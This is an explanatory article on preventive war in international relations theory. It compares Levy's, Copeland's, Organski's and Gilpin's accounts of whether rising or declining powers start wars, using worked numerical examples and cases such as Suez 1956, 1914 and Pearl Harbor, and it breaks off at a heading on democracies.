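# Preventive war by declining great powers: Copeland, Levy and the case of advanced AI

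## What preventive war is

Students of international politics have long asked when changes in the relative strength of states lead to war. Suppose one great power is gaining on another. The rising state may want more territory, trade or influence than it could get when it was weak, and it may be willing to fight for them. But its position improves every year, so it could also wait and fight later at better odds, or get the same things without fighting. The stronger state already has much of what it wants, but its odds get worse every year. If its leaders think a war is coming anyway, they have a reason to want it early.

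Scholars disagree about whether the rising or the declining state is more likely to attack. A. F. K. Organski, who devised power transition theory, held that the rising challenger starts great wars. Dale Copeland argued in 2000 that the strongest military power starts them when it expects to decline. The question has come up again with advanced AI, which could shift power quickly between states and so might give either side a reason to use force.

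A *preventive war* is a war that a state starts now because it expects to be relatively weaker later. In *Preventive War*, Jack Levy, a Rutgers University political scientist who has written on the subject since the 1980s, describes it as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states. In his account, leaders who reason this way fear losing a later war. They also expect that keeping the peace will require larger concessions, because their bargaining leverage will shrink and the adversary's demands will grow with its strength. The particular quarrels between the two states are secondary to the shift in power.

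### Prevention and preemption

A *preemptive war* is one that a state starts because it believes the other side is about to attack. People confuse it with preventive war partly because both follow the logic that it is better to fight now than later. A preventer fears a long-run shift in relative power, usually over years, whereas a preemptor fears a particular attack, usually within days or weeks, and wants the military advantage of striking first. The Pentagon's definitions, which the International Churchill Society (2013) quotes, distinguish the two by timing. Preemption requires "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent", while preventive force requires only the belief that conflict is inevitable, though not imminent, and that delay would be dangerous.

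Levy's 1987 article *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* classes Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 as preventive and its attack on Egypt's airfields in 1967 as preemptive, although other scholars dispute that the conditions for preemption existed then. Levy adds that a preventer wants war, in the sense that it would demand enormous concessions to call the war off and offer few or none itself, while a preemptor may prefer peace but feel that events have left it no choice.

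Some wars are hard to classify as either preventive or preemptive. A state with very little time left to arm or find allies before the balance turns against it is in a situation that resembles that of a state preempting an attack. Wars against hostile coalitions can be hard to classify too. Levy's example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who opened the Seven Years' War in 1756 to forestall a coalition that had not yet formed.

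Knowing who fired first also doesn't settle whether a war was preventive. Suppose a declining state A wants a war with state B but wants B to take the blame. A provokes B, and B, expecting an attack, strikes first. An observer would see a preemptive attack by B, just as if A had never wanted a war. Levy notes that only evidence about the aims of A's leaders can distinguish the two cases. Historians need the same kind of evidence to identify a war of conquest that a government justifies as prevention.

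Governments have reasons to call a preventive war preemptive. According to the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, preemption is uncontroversial and prevention is not, and many officials and analysts confused the two in the 2000s. The usual example is the Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy, which argued for preemption but extended it to threats whose time and place remained uncertain. People do excuse preemption more readily than prevention, but *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, goes too far in attributing much of the distinction to moral preference rather than analysis. Whether a government feared an attack next week or a weaker position in ten years is a question of fact, even where the archives don't settle it.

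### The preventive motivation

Levy advises against treating preventive war as a type of war. Most wars have several causes, and naming a war after one of them makes it harder to ask how much that cause contributed. The label also leaves open how strong the fear of decline must be for a war to qualify. It would be fair if that fear were sufficient by itself to bring about war, but Levy can think of no such case. When other conditions were necessary as well as the fear, the label is misleading.

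Levy therefore prefers the term *preventive motivation*, the wish to fight now rather than later at worse odds. His 1987 article treats this motivation as an "intervening variable", a link in the middle of a causal chain. Relative power shifts, leaders perceive the shift and fear its consequences, and that fear pushes them toward war. The push can be strong or weak, and other factors can add to it or cancel it. Levy still uses "preventive war" as shorthand, either for the strategy or for a war whose primary cause was the preventive motivation.

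His example of a misleading label is the war that Israel began against Egypt on 29 October 1956. Israel certainly had a preventive motive. In 1955 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, agreed to buy an unprecedented quantity of weapons from Czechoslovakia. Israeli leaders already believed that a "second round" after the war of 1948 was inevitable, and they could now expect Egypt to be much stronger when it came. Golani (2010), in *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*, describes how Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, argued that Israel was losing the deterrence it had gained in 1948–49 and should go to war at once, preferably with Egypt, its most powerful enemy. When Israel attacked, the Egyptian troops in Sinai had not yet put into operation even the small part of the Czech weapons that had arrived.

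But much else had to happen first. Egypt had barred Israeli ships from the Straits of Tiran, which connect the Gulf of Aqaba to the Red Sea. Before the arms deal became known, Israel had decided to seize the straits by force, but news of the deal stopped the operation. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's founding prime minister, ruled out any step that could lead to war until Israel had an arms deal of its own. He judged that the shift in power, though it gave Israel a reason to fight soon, made it too dangerous to fight immediately.

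French weapons removed this obstacle. In a secret agreement in June 1956, France promised Israel modern arms for air and ground warfare, and the first shipment arrived on 24 July. Also in June, Moshe Sharett, the cabinet's main opponent of military action, lost his post as foreign minister. On 26 July, Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company, and Britain and France began to prepare an invasion for reasons that had little to do with Israel's security. In October, Britain, France and Israel agreed at Sèvres, near Paris, that Israel would attack first, giving Britain and France a pretext to intervene. France undertook to protect Israel's coast and to station pilots there. Israel probably would not have attacked when it did without the French arms or the Suez crisis.

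The war also had domestic causes. *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) traces it to a severe economic crisis after the mass immigration of 1948–51. The article argues that the crisis produced a coalition of Ben-Gurion, his party's bosses and the army, each of which saw war as a way to advance its own aims. It gives these domestic factors as much weight as the external ones. That ranking would be difficult to prove, but Levy's point does not depend on it. Fear of a rearmed Egypt was one cause among several, and an analyst who calls 1956 simply "a preventive war" has decided how much each cause mattered before examining the evidence.

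### Narrow and broad definitions

Levy defines preventive war narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. A declining state can also look for allies, rearm, revive its economy or resort to covert action, but Levy's definition excludes these responses even though they may have the same aim.

Other writers define prevention more broadly. Renshon's *Why Leaders Choose War* (2006) defines it as action to forestall a grave threat to national security, which can include a loss of status or prestige. The historian Paul Schroeder includes wars that states fight to rescue an international order they believe is breaking down. The German historian Fritz Fischer used a stricter definition than Levy's, requiring that the target actually intend to attack the preventer within a few years. Levy rejects this requirement because a state's motivation depends on its beliefs,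 which may be wrong.

Britain's part in the 1956 war, unlike Israel's, shows the practical difference between the definitions. Egypt had no prospect of overtaking Britain as a military power. In Golani's account, the prime minister, Anthony Eden, feared for the route that carried Britain's oil, wanted to teach Nasser "an imperialist lesson", and was determined not to let another Hitler grow dangerously powerful. Renshon, who devotes a chapter to the Suez crisis, uses a definition that can include fears like these, while Levy's would exclude most of them. The broad definition suits a study of how leaders react to threats that they expect to become intolerable. It works badly for finding out whether shifts in power cause wars because, as Levy objects, it groups together wars with quite different causes.

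### Relative decline

A state is in *relative decline* when the ratio of its power to a rival's falls, whether or not its absolute power falls too. For example, if state A starts with 100 units of power and grows by 2 per cent a year, while state B starts with 50 units and grows by 6 per cent, A is in relative decline even though its power is growing.

| Year | A | B | A's strength divided by B's |
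|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 122 | 90 | 1.36 |
| 18 | 143 | 143 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 181 | 287 | 0.63 |

A keeps growing, but the ratio of A to B falls by nearly 4 per cent a year (1.02/1.06 is about 0.96), so A's two-to-one lead disappears after eighteen years. If A's leaders are sure that they will fight B at some point, they would rather do so in year 0 than in year 18.

The conclusion depends on a forecast. If B's growth slowed to 2 per cent after year 10, the ratio would stay at 1.36 and A would keep a lead of more than a third indefinitely. Leaders who wrongly expected B to catch up would still have the preventive motivation, because Levy bases it on the shift they perceive. A fall from 2.00 to 1.36 may already weaken A's bargaining position in a dispute, so A could have the motivation even if B never overtook it.

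The example treats power as a single quantity, but there are three kinds. *Military power* is the forces a state already has. *Economic power* is its total output. *Potential power* is the stock of people, resources and technology that could later become output. Copeland's theory relies on this distinction because a state can lead in one kind of power and trail in another. It may have the best army of its day but a smaller population and less potential for industrial growth than its neighbour.

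Leaders have worried about different kinds of decline. According to Levy, Germany in 1914 was most concerned about the forces Russia would have by 1917, while Japan in 1941 was most concerned about its shortage of resources and its inability to keep up with the American economy. Two rivals can even both believe they are losing ground if they measure power differently. Levy's 1987 article suggests this may have happened before Pearl Harbor, with Japan fearing for its regional superiority and the United States for its global position.

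Statistical measures can miss the shifts that matter most. Political scientists often use the Correlates of War data, which record things such as the size of armies, economies and populations. Egypt's purchase of Czech weapons would barely register in these data because it added no people or factories. Levy calls such changes "step-level" increases in military strength and includes technological breakthroughs among them.

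### Great powers and limited strikes

Levy's definition applies to states of any size, but Organski and Copeland wrote about great powers. A system is *bipolar* when it has two great powers, as in the Cold War, and *multipolar* when it has three or more, as in Europe before 1914. Preventive war is riskier in a multipolar system, because a state that fights its rival also weakens itself, and other great powers are close enough in strength to take advantage.

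Copeland uses *major war* to mean an all-out war among all the great powers of a system, in which some of them could be eliminated as sovereign states. The 1956 war was not a major war, because the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight in it. Britain and France did, but the other two forced them to halt within days of landing.

A limited strike on a weaker state's weapons programme is at the opposite extreme. Finkel (2024) defines a *preventive strike* as a small operation, well below the threshold of war, that delays an enemy's build-up or a specific emerging capability. His example is the 1981 bombing of Iraq's reactor. An essay in Quillette (2026) groups that raid with Israel's attacks on nuclear programmes in 2007 and 2025, and contrasts all three with wars like the one in 1956, which Israel planned as part of a larger attempt to rearrange the region.

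Levy puts strikes and wars on one continuum because the same motivation can lie behind both, but the decisions are very different. When Israel struck Iraq in 1981, it feared that Iraq would cross one threshold, the possession of nuclear weapons. It did not have to believe that Iraq would overtake it in general strength. Before such a strike, Levy writes, leaders have to judge how the target would respond, whether the strike would destroy the capability, and how soon the target could rebuild. If the target could rebuild within a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk. A great power considering major war also has to ask whether it would survive.

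The size of the operation and the strength of the target are also separate matters. *Preemptive and Preventive War*, a taxonomy for American policymakers, treats the choice between a strike and a campaign separately from the choice between preemption and prevention. In 2003 the United States invaded and occupied Iraq, a far weaker state, with the fear of an Iraqi nuclear weapon as a primary public rationale. Conversely, a small strike on another great power's weapons programme would take few resources, but the target could respond with a full-scale war.

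## Organski's rising challenger and the argument for waiting

A. F. K. Organski, an American political scientist, set out power transition theory in his textbook *World Politics* (1958). At the time, many scholars believed an even balance of power kept the peace, because a state would hesitate to attack another as strong as itself. Organski thought peace was safest when one state was far stronger than any other, and that the danger came when a second state caught up.

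His argument runs as follows:

1. A leading state runs the international order, meaning the formal and informal rules by which states conduct diplomacy and trade. It did most to write the rules and gains most from them.
2. Another state grows quickly. It is dissatisfied with what it gets under the existing rules.
3. The growing state reaches rough equality with the leader, so it now has a real chance of winning a war.
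4. It fights to replace the rules with ones that suit it better.

Henripin (2007), in *Taking Strategic Interactions Seriously*, explains that dissatisfaction gives the challenger the will to fight and equality in power with the dominant state gives it the opportunity. Organski wrote that one could almost say that the rise of such a challenger "guarantees a major war". Yet the United States overtook Britain peacefully, and the Soviet Union gained on the United States without a war between them. Organski's supporters can answer that the Americans were content with the British order and that the Soviet Union never caught up. But the theory gives little guidance on how to recognise a dissatisfied state before it attacks. Henripin cites Oneal and colleagues (1998), who complain that the theory does not identify which benefits of the order states might fight over.

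A passage in P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory* calls Organski's policy prescriptions conservative. If protecting the status quo is the best guarantee of peace, Americans should resist any erosion of their country's predominance.

### Why the leader might hold back

Organski's "dominant nation" is the state that leads the international order. Copeland uses "dominant" for the state with the most military power, whether or not it has much say over the rules of that order. Before 1914, Britain was dominant in Organski's sense and Germany in Copeland's. So when they disagree about whether the dominant state starts great wars, they are partly talking about different states.

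Organski expected the leader to hold back, partly because it gains most from the existing order and so has least to win by overturning that order in a war. He also thought that events had refuted the argument for waiting, which Copeland pressed some forty years later. Organski granted that one might expect a wise challenger to wait until it was as strong as the leader and the leader's allies together, in which case any earlier war would be a preventive war by the leader. But Germany, Italy and Japan had attacked before they equalled the coalition against them, and the leading states had not struck first.

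Neither reason is conclusive. A state that is satisfied today may still fight if it expects to lose what it has. Germany's attacks are evidence against the argument for waiting only if Germany was still rising at the time, which Copeland denies.

Later supporters of the theory looked for statistical evidence. Lemke (2003) reported that the preventive motive was not a strong correlate of war. Henripin objects that the test covered all 68,853 "dyad-years" in the data (a dyad-year is one pair of states in one year) and did not separate leading states and their challengers from everyone else. This is a good objection, because a motive that mattered greatly in a handful of pairs could easily disappear in an average over so many. Henripin also repeats a criticism by DiCicco and Levy (1999) that the timing of a war depends on both sides' choices, so a theory that covers only the challenger's choices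 cannot rule out an attack by the leader. However, Organski and his co-author Jacek Kugler mention in *The War Ledger* (1980), which P2P Foundation excerpts, that either side of a shift in power may start a war.

### Gilpin's declining leader

Robert Gilpin, a Princeton political scientist, also described an order that a leading state has built and a rising state wants to change, but he expected declining leaders to fight quite often. Gilpin (1981) argues in *War and Change in World Politics* that a leader's military and economic techniques spread to other states, which can copy them without paying to develop them. The leader's advantage shrinks while the cost of defending its position rises. Changing the rules becomes easier for the rising state, so it demands more changes. The division of territory and influence still reflects the old distribution of power, and the mismatch grows until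 a state corrects it.

The leading state can look for new resources through taxes or innovation, or it can cut its costs by giving up commitments or moving to a frontier that is easier to defend. It might also use its remaining military advantage to destroy the challenger. Gilpin calls preventive war the "first and most attractive response" to decline, and he claims that statesmen who saw a choice between declining and fighting have usually fought. He thinks they rarely retrench voluntarily, because allies and rivals see concessions as a sign that the state is weakening. But he warns that leaders who start a preventive war soon lose control of it.

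Gilpin's model case is the Peloponnesian War of 431 BC, in which Sparta, the traditional leader of the Greeks, fought the rising power of Athens. Gilpin wrote in 1981 that Sparta started the war to crush Athens while it still could. *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin 1988) gives a slightly different account, in which Sparta delivered an ultimatum that forced Athens to declare war. In that version, Sparta, the declining state, still brought the war about, although Athens declared it.

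Gilpin does not say when a declining leader will fight and when it will retrench. Henripin traces this gap to Gilpin's method, in which each state weighs costs and benefits largely on its own. But the cost of changing the international order depends on how hard the leader will resist, and the leader's decision depends on what it thinks the challenger intends. Gilpin does not blame only declining leaders for war. He quotes with approval a historian's claim that growing economic powers have always attacked richer civilisations in decline. Copeland groups him with Organski as a theorist who expects the rising state to attack, but Gilpin thinks a declining leader may attack too.

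### The argument for waiting

Copeland objects that Organski has given the challenger no good reason to attack while it is still rising. His argument needs four premises:

- A rising state will be militarily stronger later than it is now.
- A stronger state wins its wars faster and at less cost.
- Whatever the state wants from victory, it will get at least as much by winning later.
- It loses nothing important by waiting.

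If all of these premises hold, a rising state should keep the peace until its power peaks. Copeland does not spell out the premise that a rising state loses nothing by waiting, but most replies to him are arguments against it.

Copeland argues that a rising state should wait even if, like Organski's challenger, it wants status and rewards as well as security, because a quick, easy victory at the height of its power would bring it more status than fighting earlier would. This is plausible for a state that wants to be first in the world, but less so for one whose leaders feel humiliated and want to respond now. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow uses a data set of wars since 1648 to argue that rising, great and dominant powers have fought for standing far more often than for security or material gain, and he finds no support in it for power transition theory. His finding about motives also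 challenges Copeland's assumption that states seek security.

Levy adds a psychological reason to wait. In experiments, people generally choose a sure gain over a gamble whose average payoff is 20 to 30 per cent higher. The leaders of a rising state have a nearly certain gain ahead of them, so they should prefer not to gamble it on a war. This support is modest, since the experiments studied individuals choosing between lotteries rather than governments deciding whether to go to war.

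### Reasons not to wait

One reply is that leaders are impatient. Henripin thinks that only leaders so short-sighted that they ignore the future altogether would fight on reaching equality if they expected to keep rising. A calculation suggests that much milder impatience could be enough. In the earlier example, state B starts with half of state A's power but grows faster. Suppose that B's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined power, that victory is worth 100 to B, and that war subtracts 30 whether B wins or loses. Fighting in a given year is then worth 100 times B's share, minus 30. If B's leaders discount the future at 5 per cent a year, they divide this figure by 1.05 for every year they have to wait.

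| Year of war | B's share of combined power | Value to B with no discounting | At 5 per cent a year | At 10 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 42% | 12.3 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| 18 | 50% | 20.0 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 61% | 31.3 | 7.2 | 1.8 |

Perfectly patient leaders should wait for as long as B keeps gaining. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the best time to fight is year 18, when B draws level with A. At 10 per cent it is about year 7, when B has only two-thirds of A's power. These numbers are invented, and others would give different dates, but the results show that the argument for waiting depends on how fast the odds improve compared with how much leaders dislike delay.

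The calculation also assumes that B gets nothing until it fights. In practice a rising state can often win concessions peacefully, which makes waiting more attractive. Kim and Morrow argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) that if both sides foresee a shift in power, the declining state will grant the rising state's demands as that state grows, so grievances should never build up enough to cause a huge war. Later theorists explain why such bargains can fail. In Kim and Morrow's model, a rising state is generally more willing to fight when its leaders like risk, are unhappy with the status quo and expect war to do them little harm. Organski suggested that a very rapid rise could also make a challenger more willing to fight. Levy thinks its effect on the stronger state's fears matters more.

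Growth may also stall, which is a serious problem for any argument that assumes rising states will keep rising. WordDisk's *Power Transition Theory* summarises a 2023 argument about "peaking powers", which holds that rising states lash out when they see that they will not catch up after all. If a state's leaders expect to stall while their rivals keep growing, they expect relative decline and have the same preventive motive as any other declining state. The challenger then starts the war, as Organski said, but does so because it fears decline, as Copeland argued. If the leaders expect only to level off, without falling back relative to their rivals, they have no more reason to hurry than before.

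A state can lose a particular opportunity even while its overall power is growing. Levy suggests that Japan, then a rising power, may have gone to war with Russia in 1904 partly because it feared the completion of Russia's railway in Manchuria. The railway would help Russia use its strength in the region, so Japan could be gaining power overall and still expect worse odds in a later war with Russia. Copeland could call this a case of decline. But if every passing opportunity counts as decline, the claim that only declining states attack becomes true by definition and therefore uninformative. To avoid this, he has to specify in advance which rival and which kind of power count.

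Waiting is safe only if the leader lets the challenger grow in peace. If Gilpin is right about how declining leaders behave, the challenger cannot rely on that. Levy points out that when both sides in a crisis are considering a first strike, the stronger one may be able to absorb the first blow, as Israel did in 1973, but the weaker one rarely can. A challenger that has not yet caught up might therefore attack because it expects an attack. It could reduce the danger by keeping a low profile while it grows, as Henripin recommends, though not every challenger will manage this. Such a war would be preemptive on the challenger's side, and its underlying cause would be the leader's fear of decline.

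The best reply for a defender of Organski is therefore that leaders may be impatient, or that they may enjoy risk or be unable to bear an insult. Only this reply explains why a state would attack when it expected its position to keep improving and did not fear being attacked.

### The timing of the world wars

In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler compared the dates of great wars with the dates at which challengers overtook leaders, measuring power mainly by total output. Based on the original form of their theory, they expected Germany to fight before it overtook Britain. But according to the passages that Copeland quotes, they found that Germany had "clearly surpassed" Britain by 1913 and had a "significant advantage" by 1939, so both world wars began after Germany had overtaken Britain.

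Organski and Kugler dealt with this by counting allies. Germany had overtaken Britain, but Germany and its allies had not yet overtaken Britain and its allies. The political scientist Woosang Kim developed the idea statistically in several articles, including *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* (1992). Copeland reports that Kim found that major wars occurred at rough equality only when he added the strength of allies to that of the great powers. Kim and Morrow's explanation is that a declining state looks for allies to make up for its lost strength, so the real transition may come some time after the rising state's own resources have passed those of the declining state.

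Copeland thinks that defenders of power transition theory concede the main point by making this change. He cites work by Kugler and William Domke on the military power that states actually brought to bear. They estimate that Germany in 1914 was almost as powerful as Britain, France and Russia combined. In 1939–40 it was almost twice as strong as Britain and France combined, and in 1941–42 it matched the Soviet Union in the east while still fighting in the west. A state that was merely Britain's equal could hardly have had this much power. The theory's defenders therefore agree with Copeland that Germany was much stronger than any other single state when it went to war. His own theory starts from such a state, one that has military superiority and expects to lose it.

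The concession is real, but it supports only half of his argument, because evidence that Germany was the strongest military power does not show that its leaders feared decline. The amended theory also keeps Organski's central idea, that war comes when the two sides are nearly equal, and changes only what counts as a side.

That change makes the theory harder to test. States can gain or lose allies much faster than they can build factories, and an analyst who knows how a war went can choose a list of allies that makes the two sides look even. The United States, for example, joined the coalition against Germany in 1917 and in 1941. Counting its output from the start of either war would greatly change the balance.

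Kim and Morrow doubt that anyone chose the world wars, because they think no state starts a war that it expects to be long and bloody. In their view, changes in relative power cause small wars, which become big ones when linked disputes draw in other great powers. The First World War began as Austria's war on Serbia, and the Second as Germany's war on Poland. If they are right, neither a challenger's ambition nor a leader's fear explains the size of these wars, although either might explain how they began. Their view also conflicts with Copeland's claim that declining states sometimes choose major war fully aware of the risks.

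### Germany as challenger and as declining power

Organski and Copeland disagree partly because they measure power differently. Levy observes that which state counts as the leader and which as the challenger depends on which region one treats as the international system and what one takes to be the basis of power. Britain led in 1900 if the system is the whole world and power means wealth, trade and navies, but Germany led if the system is continental Europe and power means armies.

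| Rival | What one compares | Germany's position before 1914 | Germany's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Total output and influence over the international order | Rising, and ahead in output by 1913 | Organski's challenger |
| Russia | Military power, now and in the future | Ahead, but expecting to lose its lead | Copeland's dominant state in decline |

Both descriptions are accurate. Henripin applies a game-theoretic model to Britain and Germany between 1871 and 1914 and concludes that the war resulted from a German challenge to the British-led order. Because his study concentrates on those two states, it was unlikely to find that Russia was the main cause. Copeland criticizes Organski on similar grounds. He argues that a theory about the leader and one challenger may work when there are only two great powers, but that in a multipolar system the other great powers also affect those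 two states' calculations.

The choice of how to measure power explains only part of the disagreement, because the two theories also lead to different predictions in hypothetical cases. Suppose Russia had stagnated after 1905 while Germany kept gaining on Britain. Organski would still have expected a war between Germany and Britain, while Copeland would have expected Germany to wait and grow. Now suppose Germany's economy had stayed well behind Britain's, but Germany had the best army in Europe and faced a fast-growing Russia. Copeland would have expected war, while Organski would have seen no challenger strong enough to start one.

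Germany was overtaking Britain while worrying about Russia, so the date of the war fits both theories. To choose between them, historians have to find out which rival mattered more to German leaders when they decided to risk war in July 1914.

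## Levy on when decline becomes a motive for war

Most states in relative decline do not attack anyone. Even if historians could show that German leaders feared Russia more than Britain in 1914, they would still have to explain why this fear led to war. Levy addressed the general problem in his 1987 article by listing conditions that make the preventive motivation stronger or weaker.

### Levy's objections to earlier theories

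Organski had his own list of factors, which Walker (2008) summarises in *Strategies of Prevention*. They include the challenger's size, speed of growth and dissatisfaction, the leading state's inflexibility, and the lack of any tradition of friendship between the two states. The list omits the leading state's chances of winning a war today, which are central to Levy's account.

Levy also thought that theorists of power transitions had looked for the preventive motive in too few states. They studied the leader of an international system and its main challenger, but any state can decline relative to a particular adversary. His example was Japan, which was weaker than the United States when it attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. He still expected the motive to be more common in leading states, because they have the most influence over how the system distributes benefits and so have more to lose.

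Levy argued that two rivals can fear each other's growth at the same time. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, France feared the rise of Prussia while Prussia worried about reforms to the French army. Levy therefore disagreed with the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder, who had written that only one side has an incentive to strike first in a preventive war.

Levy objects that Lebow's work on "windows of opportunity" concentrates on states with a favourable balance of power rather than on states that expect to lose one. A state that is stronger than its rival and expects to remain so has an opportunity to attack but no preventive motive, because it can attack just as easily later.

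### Comparing war now with war later

In Levy's account, leaders weigh the risk that waiting will lead to a worse war or larger concessions against the risk that they will lose a war now or suffer too much in winning it.

A simple calculation, which is not Levy's, shows how these risks combine. As before, state A starts with twice state B's power, the prize is worth 100, war costs 30, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined power. But now A already holds the prize, and whoever wins a war keeps it for good. A war now is worth about 37 to A (67 minus 30). A war in year 18, when the two states are equal, is worth only 20. But the later war may never happen, and if A keeps the peace and gives nothing up, waiting is worth 100.

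The table shows how likely a later war must be before A does better by attacking now.

| What A expects | If A would otherwise keep everything | If A would otherwise concede half |
|---|---|---|
| A later war at even odds (year 18) | 79% | 44% |
| A later war at worse odds (year 30) | 69% | 32% |
| A later war at even odds, but a war now would cost 50 | Never | Never |

Although A's odds get worse every year, it should wait unless it thinks a later war is about 80 per cent likely. That figure falls to 44 per cent if A expects B to extract half the prize by bargaining. If another great power would join B today and raise the cost of war to 50, A should not attack at all. Decline alone is therefore a weak reason to fight, because A's leaders also need to believe that B will use its strength against them.

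Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, doubted that leaders could know this. Levy quotes his remark that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death". Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, quotes another passage in which Bismarck says he always opposed fighting a war merely because it might later prove inevitable, since he could not see the future.

### The decline and the rival's intentions

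Leaders have a stronger motive for war when they expect a larger decline, because a larger gap means a worse defeat or larger concessions later. Levy therefore considers a shift that leaves the rival stronger than the declining state more dangerous than one that only narrows the gap. In 1904 Japan had reason to fear Russia's new railway, its growing Far Eastern fleet and its fortification of Port Arthur, the Russian naval base in Manchuria.

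A rapid decline also strengthens the motive for preventive war. Leaders rarely know how strong the rival will eventually become, so they treat the speed of its rise as a clue. A fast rise leaves them less time to rearm, find allies or reach a settlement. Egypt's 1955 arms deal alarmed Israel partly because a country can import weapons much faster than it can build up its industry.

Leaders who think their state's decline is temporary or reversible have less reason to fight. Levy attributes Britain's appeasement of Germany in the 1930s largely to a belief that Germany's gains would not last. A state may also be able to restore its position by reviving its economy. This takes years, so it works better against a distant threat than an immediate one.

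The motive grows stronger as leaders come to think a later war more likely. Levy notes that statesmen often call a war "inevitable" when they presumably mean very probable. Frederick the Great acted on such a belief when he attacked in 1756, as did the elder Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian and later German chief of staff, when he recommended preventive war against France in 1867 and against Russia in 1887. A long rivalry or an unresolved territorial dispute makes such beliefs more plausible. Leaders may order a limited strike even when they are much less sure that war is coming, because it carries fewer risks.

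### The odds of winning now

A preventive war is more attractive to a state that is more likely to win and expects to lose less, so weak states rarely start one, even when they are falling further behind. Levy's main exception is Japan in 1941.

But Levy notes in a footnote that the effect has a limit. If a state is so strong that it is almost certain to win, its rival is probably too weak to threaten it soon, so the stronger state can wait. The motive should therefore be strongest when the declining state has a useful but shrinking advantage. A much weaker rival that is about to acquire nuclear weapons is an exception, as Iraq was for Israel in 1981.

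Levy thinks the motive is weakest when the two sides have nearly equal forces, which is about when Organski expected war. Both claims can be true if wars at near equality have other causes, such as a challenger's ambition. But if fear of decline causes most great wars, many of them should begin while the declining state is still clearly ahead.

Offensive technology also improves an attacker's odds, but Levy warns against giving it too much weight, because it matters most when the two sides are close in strength, and he expects the preventive motive to be weak then.

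### Allies and other great powers

Allies can weaken the motive for preventive war by giving a declining state another way to protect itself, but Levy suspects that great powers hesitate to rely on them for long. Alliances often depend on domestic politics and personalities, and they do nothing to stop the rival from growing. A preventive war sometimes offers hope of removing the threat altogether.

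The odds of winning now also depend on how other great powers react. They tend to align against the strongest state, so it has to consider whether attacking one rival would bring others into the war. Levy's main exception is a challenger with a revolutionary ideology, such as France in 1792, because other governments may fear for their own survival and help attack it. He also cites the historian Alfred Vagts, who thought a coalition could not easily start a preventive war unless one member dominated it.

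Allies can therefore make preventive war more or less likely. A defensive alliance may reassure a declining state enough to keep it at peace, while an ally willing to join an attack may make war seem easier. Levy's hypotheses are more useful when an analyst asks what a particular ally has promised to do.

### Attitudes to risk

The experiments that lead Levy to expect caution from rising states suggest that declining states will take more risks. People who face a certain loss tend to gamble, even when they lose more on average by gambling. If leaders see decline as a certain loss, they may choose war even though they expect it, on average, to leave them worse off than decline would. Levy thinks Japan's attack on the United States fits this pattern. Japan's leaders saw a bleak future and shrinking opportunities, and they accepted a very large risk.

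The strategist Bernard Brodie thought that politicians would not normally gamble everything for "a highly speculative long-term gain". Levy replies that leaders often take excessive risks to keep what they already have. Research also suggests that people discount future losses less than future gains, which would lead leaders to give more weight to the harm from decline.

But Levy recognises that waiting is also a gamble. The rival may stop growing, or may not want to fight. Japan's leaders had convinced themselves that waiting meant defeat, but leaders who still see some chance that waiting will turn out well are choosing between two gambles rather than between a gamble and a certain loss.

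### Soldiers and civilians

The preventive motive is more likely to lead to war when soldiers have more influence over policy. Preventive war requires an offensive plan, and armed forces often prefer offensive plans. Civilians who know little about military matters may also defer to their generals. Levy's main example is Germany, where Bismarck blocked several military demands for preventive war. The army gradually gained influence after he left office in 1890, but civilian leaders still rejected its demands in 1905, 1909 and 1912.

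Soldiers do not all agree about preventive war. Vagts found that younger officers in Germany and Austria were the most eager for it. Levy's condition concerns how much influence advocates of war have, so their access to decision-makers matters more than the number of officers who share their view.

Domestic troubles can also strengthen the motive. Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austrian chief of staff before the First World War, wanted to settle what he considered an inevitable conflict soon, because he feared that national divisions would make the army unwilling to fight for the empire's Germans and Magyars. A government that is losing support may also hope that a war will unite the country. Economic decline can produce both motives, since it weakens the army and makes the government unpopular. Historians then have difficulty separating them.

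### One motive among several

Levy's conditions can work against each other. In 1955 Israel failed to obtain arms from France or the United States, and Levy argues that this strengthened its preventive motive by leaving it without a safer remedy. By that reasoning, French arms in 1956 should have weakened the motive, but they also improved Israel's chances of winning, and Israel attacked. Levy does not weight the conditions, so an analyst cannot use them to predict which effect will be larger.

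This makes it easy to explain almost any decision afterwards. An analyst can say that a declining state fought because its leaders expected a later war, or that it stayed at peace because they disliked the odds. A fair test would measure the conditions before the decision and include declining states that did nothing. Levy adds that a complete test must include periods when power was not shifting, to find out how often states go to war without this motive.

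Walker studied how Britain (1816–1914), Russia and the Soviet Union (1816–1997), and the United States (1816–1996) responded to decline. He found that they usually preferred responses short of force and rarely acted in ways likely to lead to armed conflict. Britain, for example, responded to Japan's rise by allying with it. Three countries are too few to establish how often decline leads to war, but the finding supports Levy's view that the preventive motive is rarely enough by itself to cause war.

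Copeland gives decline a larger role than Levy does. Levy offers separate hypotheses about why a state might fight, while Copeland combines several of them into one theory about the strongest military power. Levy holds that decline can also give a weaker state a motive for war, and that even a strong motive may not lead to war.

Japan's attack in 1941 fits Levy's account more easily than Copeland's, because Japan was not the strongest military power. It does not refute Copeland, who also explains the attack as a preventive war. Copeland's theory about the strongest power concerns who starts major wars, whereas Levy's conditions apply to wars of any size. The two disagree more directly about cases where the strongest power expects a steep decline but has cautious leaders or firm civilian control of the army. Levy would expect these conditions to reduce the danger considerably.

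### Democracies and preventive war

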